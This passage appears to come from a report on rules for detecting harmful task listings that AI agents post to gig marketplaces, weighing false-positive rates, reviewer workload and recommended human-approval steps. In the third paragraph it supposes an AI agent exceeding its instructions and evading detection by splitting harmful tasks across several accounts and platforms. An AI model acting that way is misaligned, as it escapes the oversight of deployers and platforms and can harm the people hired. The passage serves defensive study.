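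These results probably overstate how well the rules work. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the listings, then tested them on the same listings. They also didn't count obvious tests and spam as false positives. Their six categories of abuse contain no more than 35 listings, so it isn't clear what the other 16 were. They describe the rules as a minimum, since the abuse was crude and a more careful poster could evade the rules.

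Still, rules like these would take little work to run. One false positive among 252 other listings is a rate of 0.4%. Suppose a site has 100,000 listings, ten of them belong to a seriously harmful project, and the rules catch five of those. At that rate, the rules would also flag about 400 harmless listings, so only about one flagged listing in 80 would belong to the harmful project. At five minutes each, one person could review all the flagged listings in about 34 hours.

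The reviewer might still approve the five, because a harmful project can consist of tasks that each look harmless. The platform is more likely to notice if it compares listings from the same account or payment card. This won't work if the AI spreads its tasks over several accounts and platforms, unless the platforms share information.

Mehta and Deshkumar also recommend limiting how many listings an account can post, telling workers whether a listing came from the website or from software, and requiring human approval for high-risk tasks. They would build the approval step into both the marketplaces and the software that connects agents to them. Approval gives the deployer a chance to stop an agent that has exceeded its instructions before it hires anyone, but if the deployer intends the harm, someone else has to review the task.
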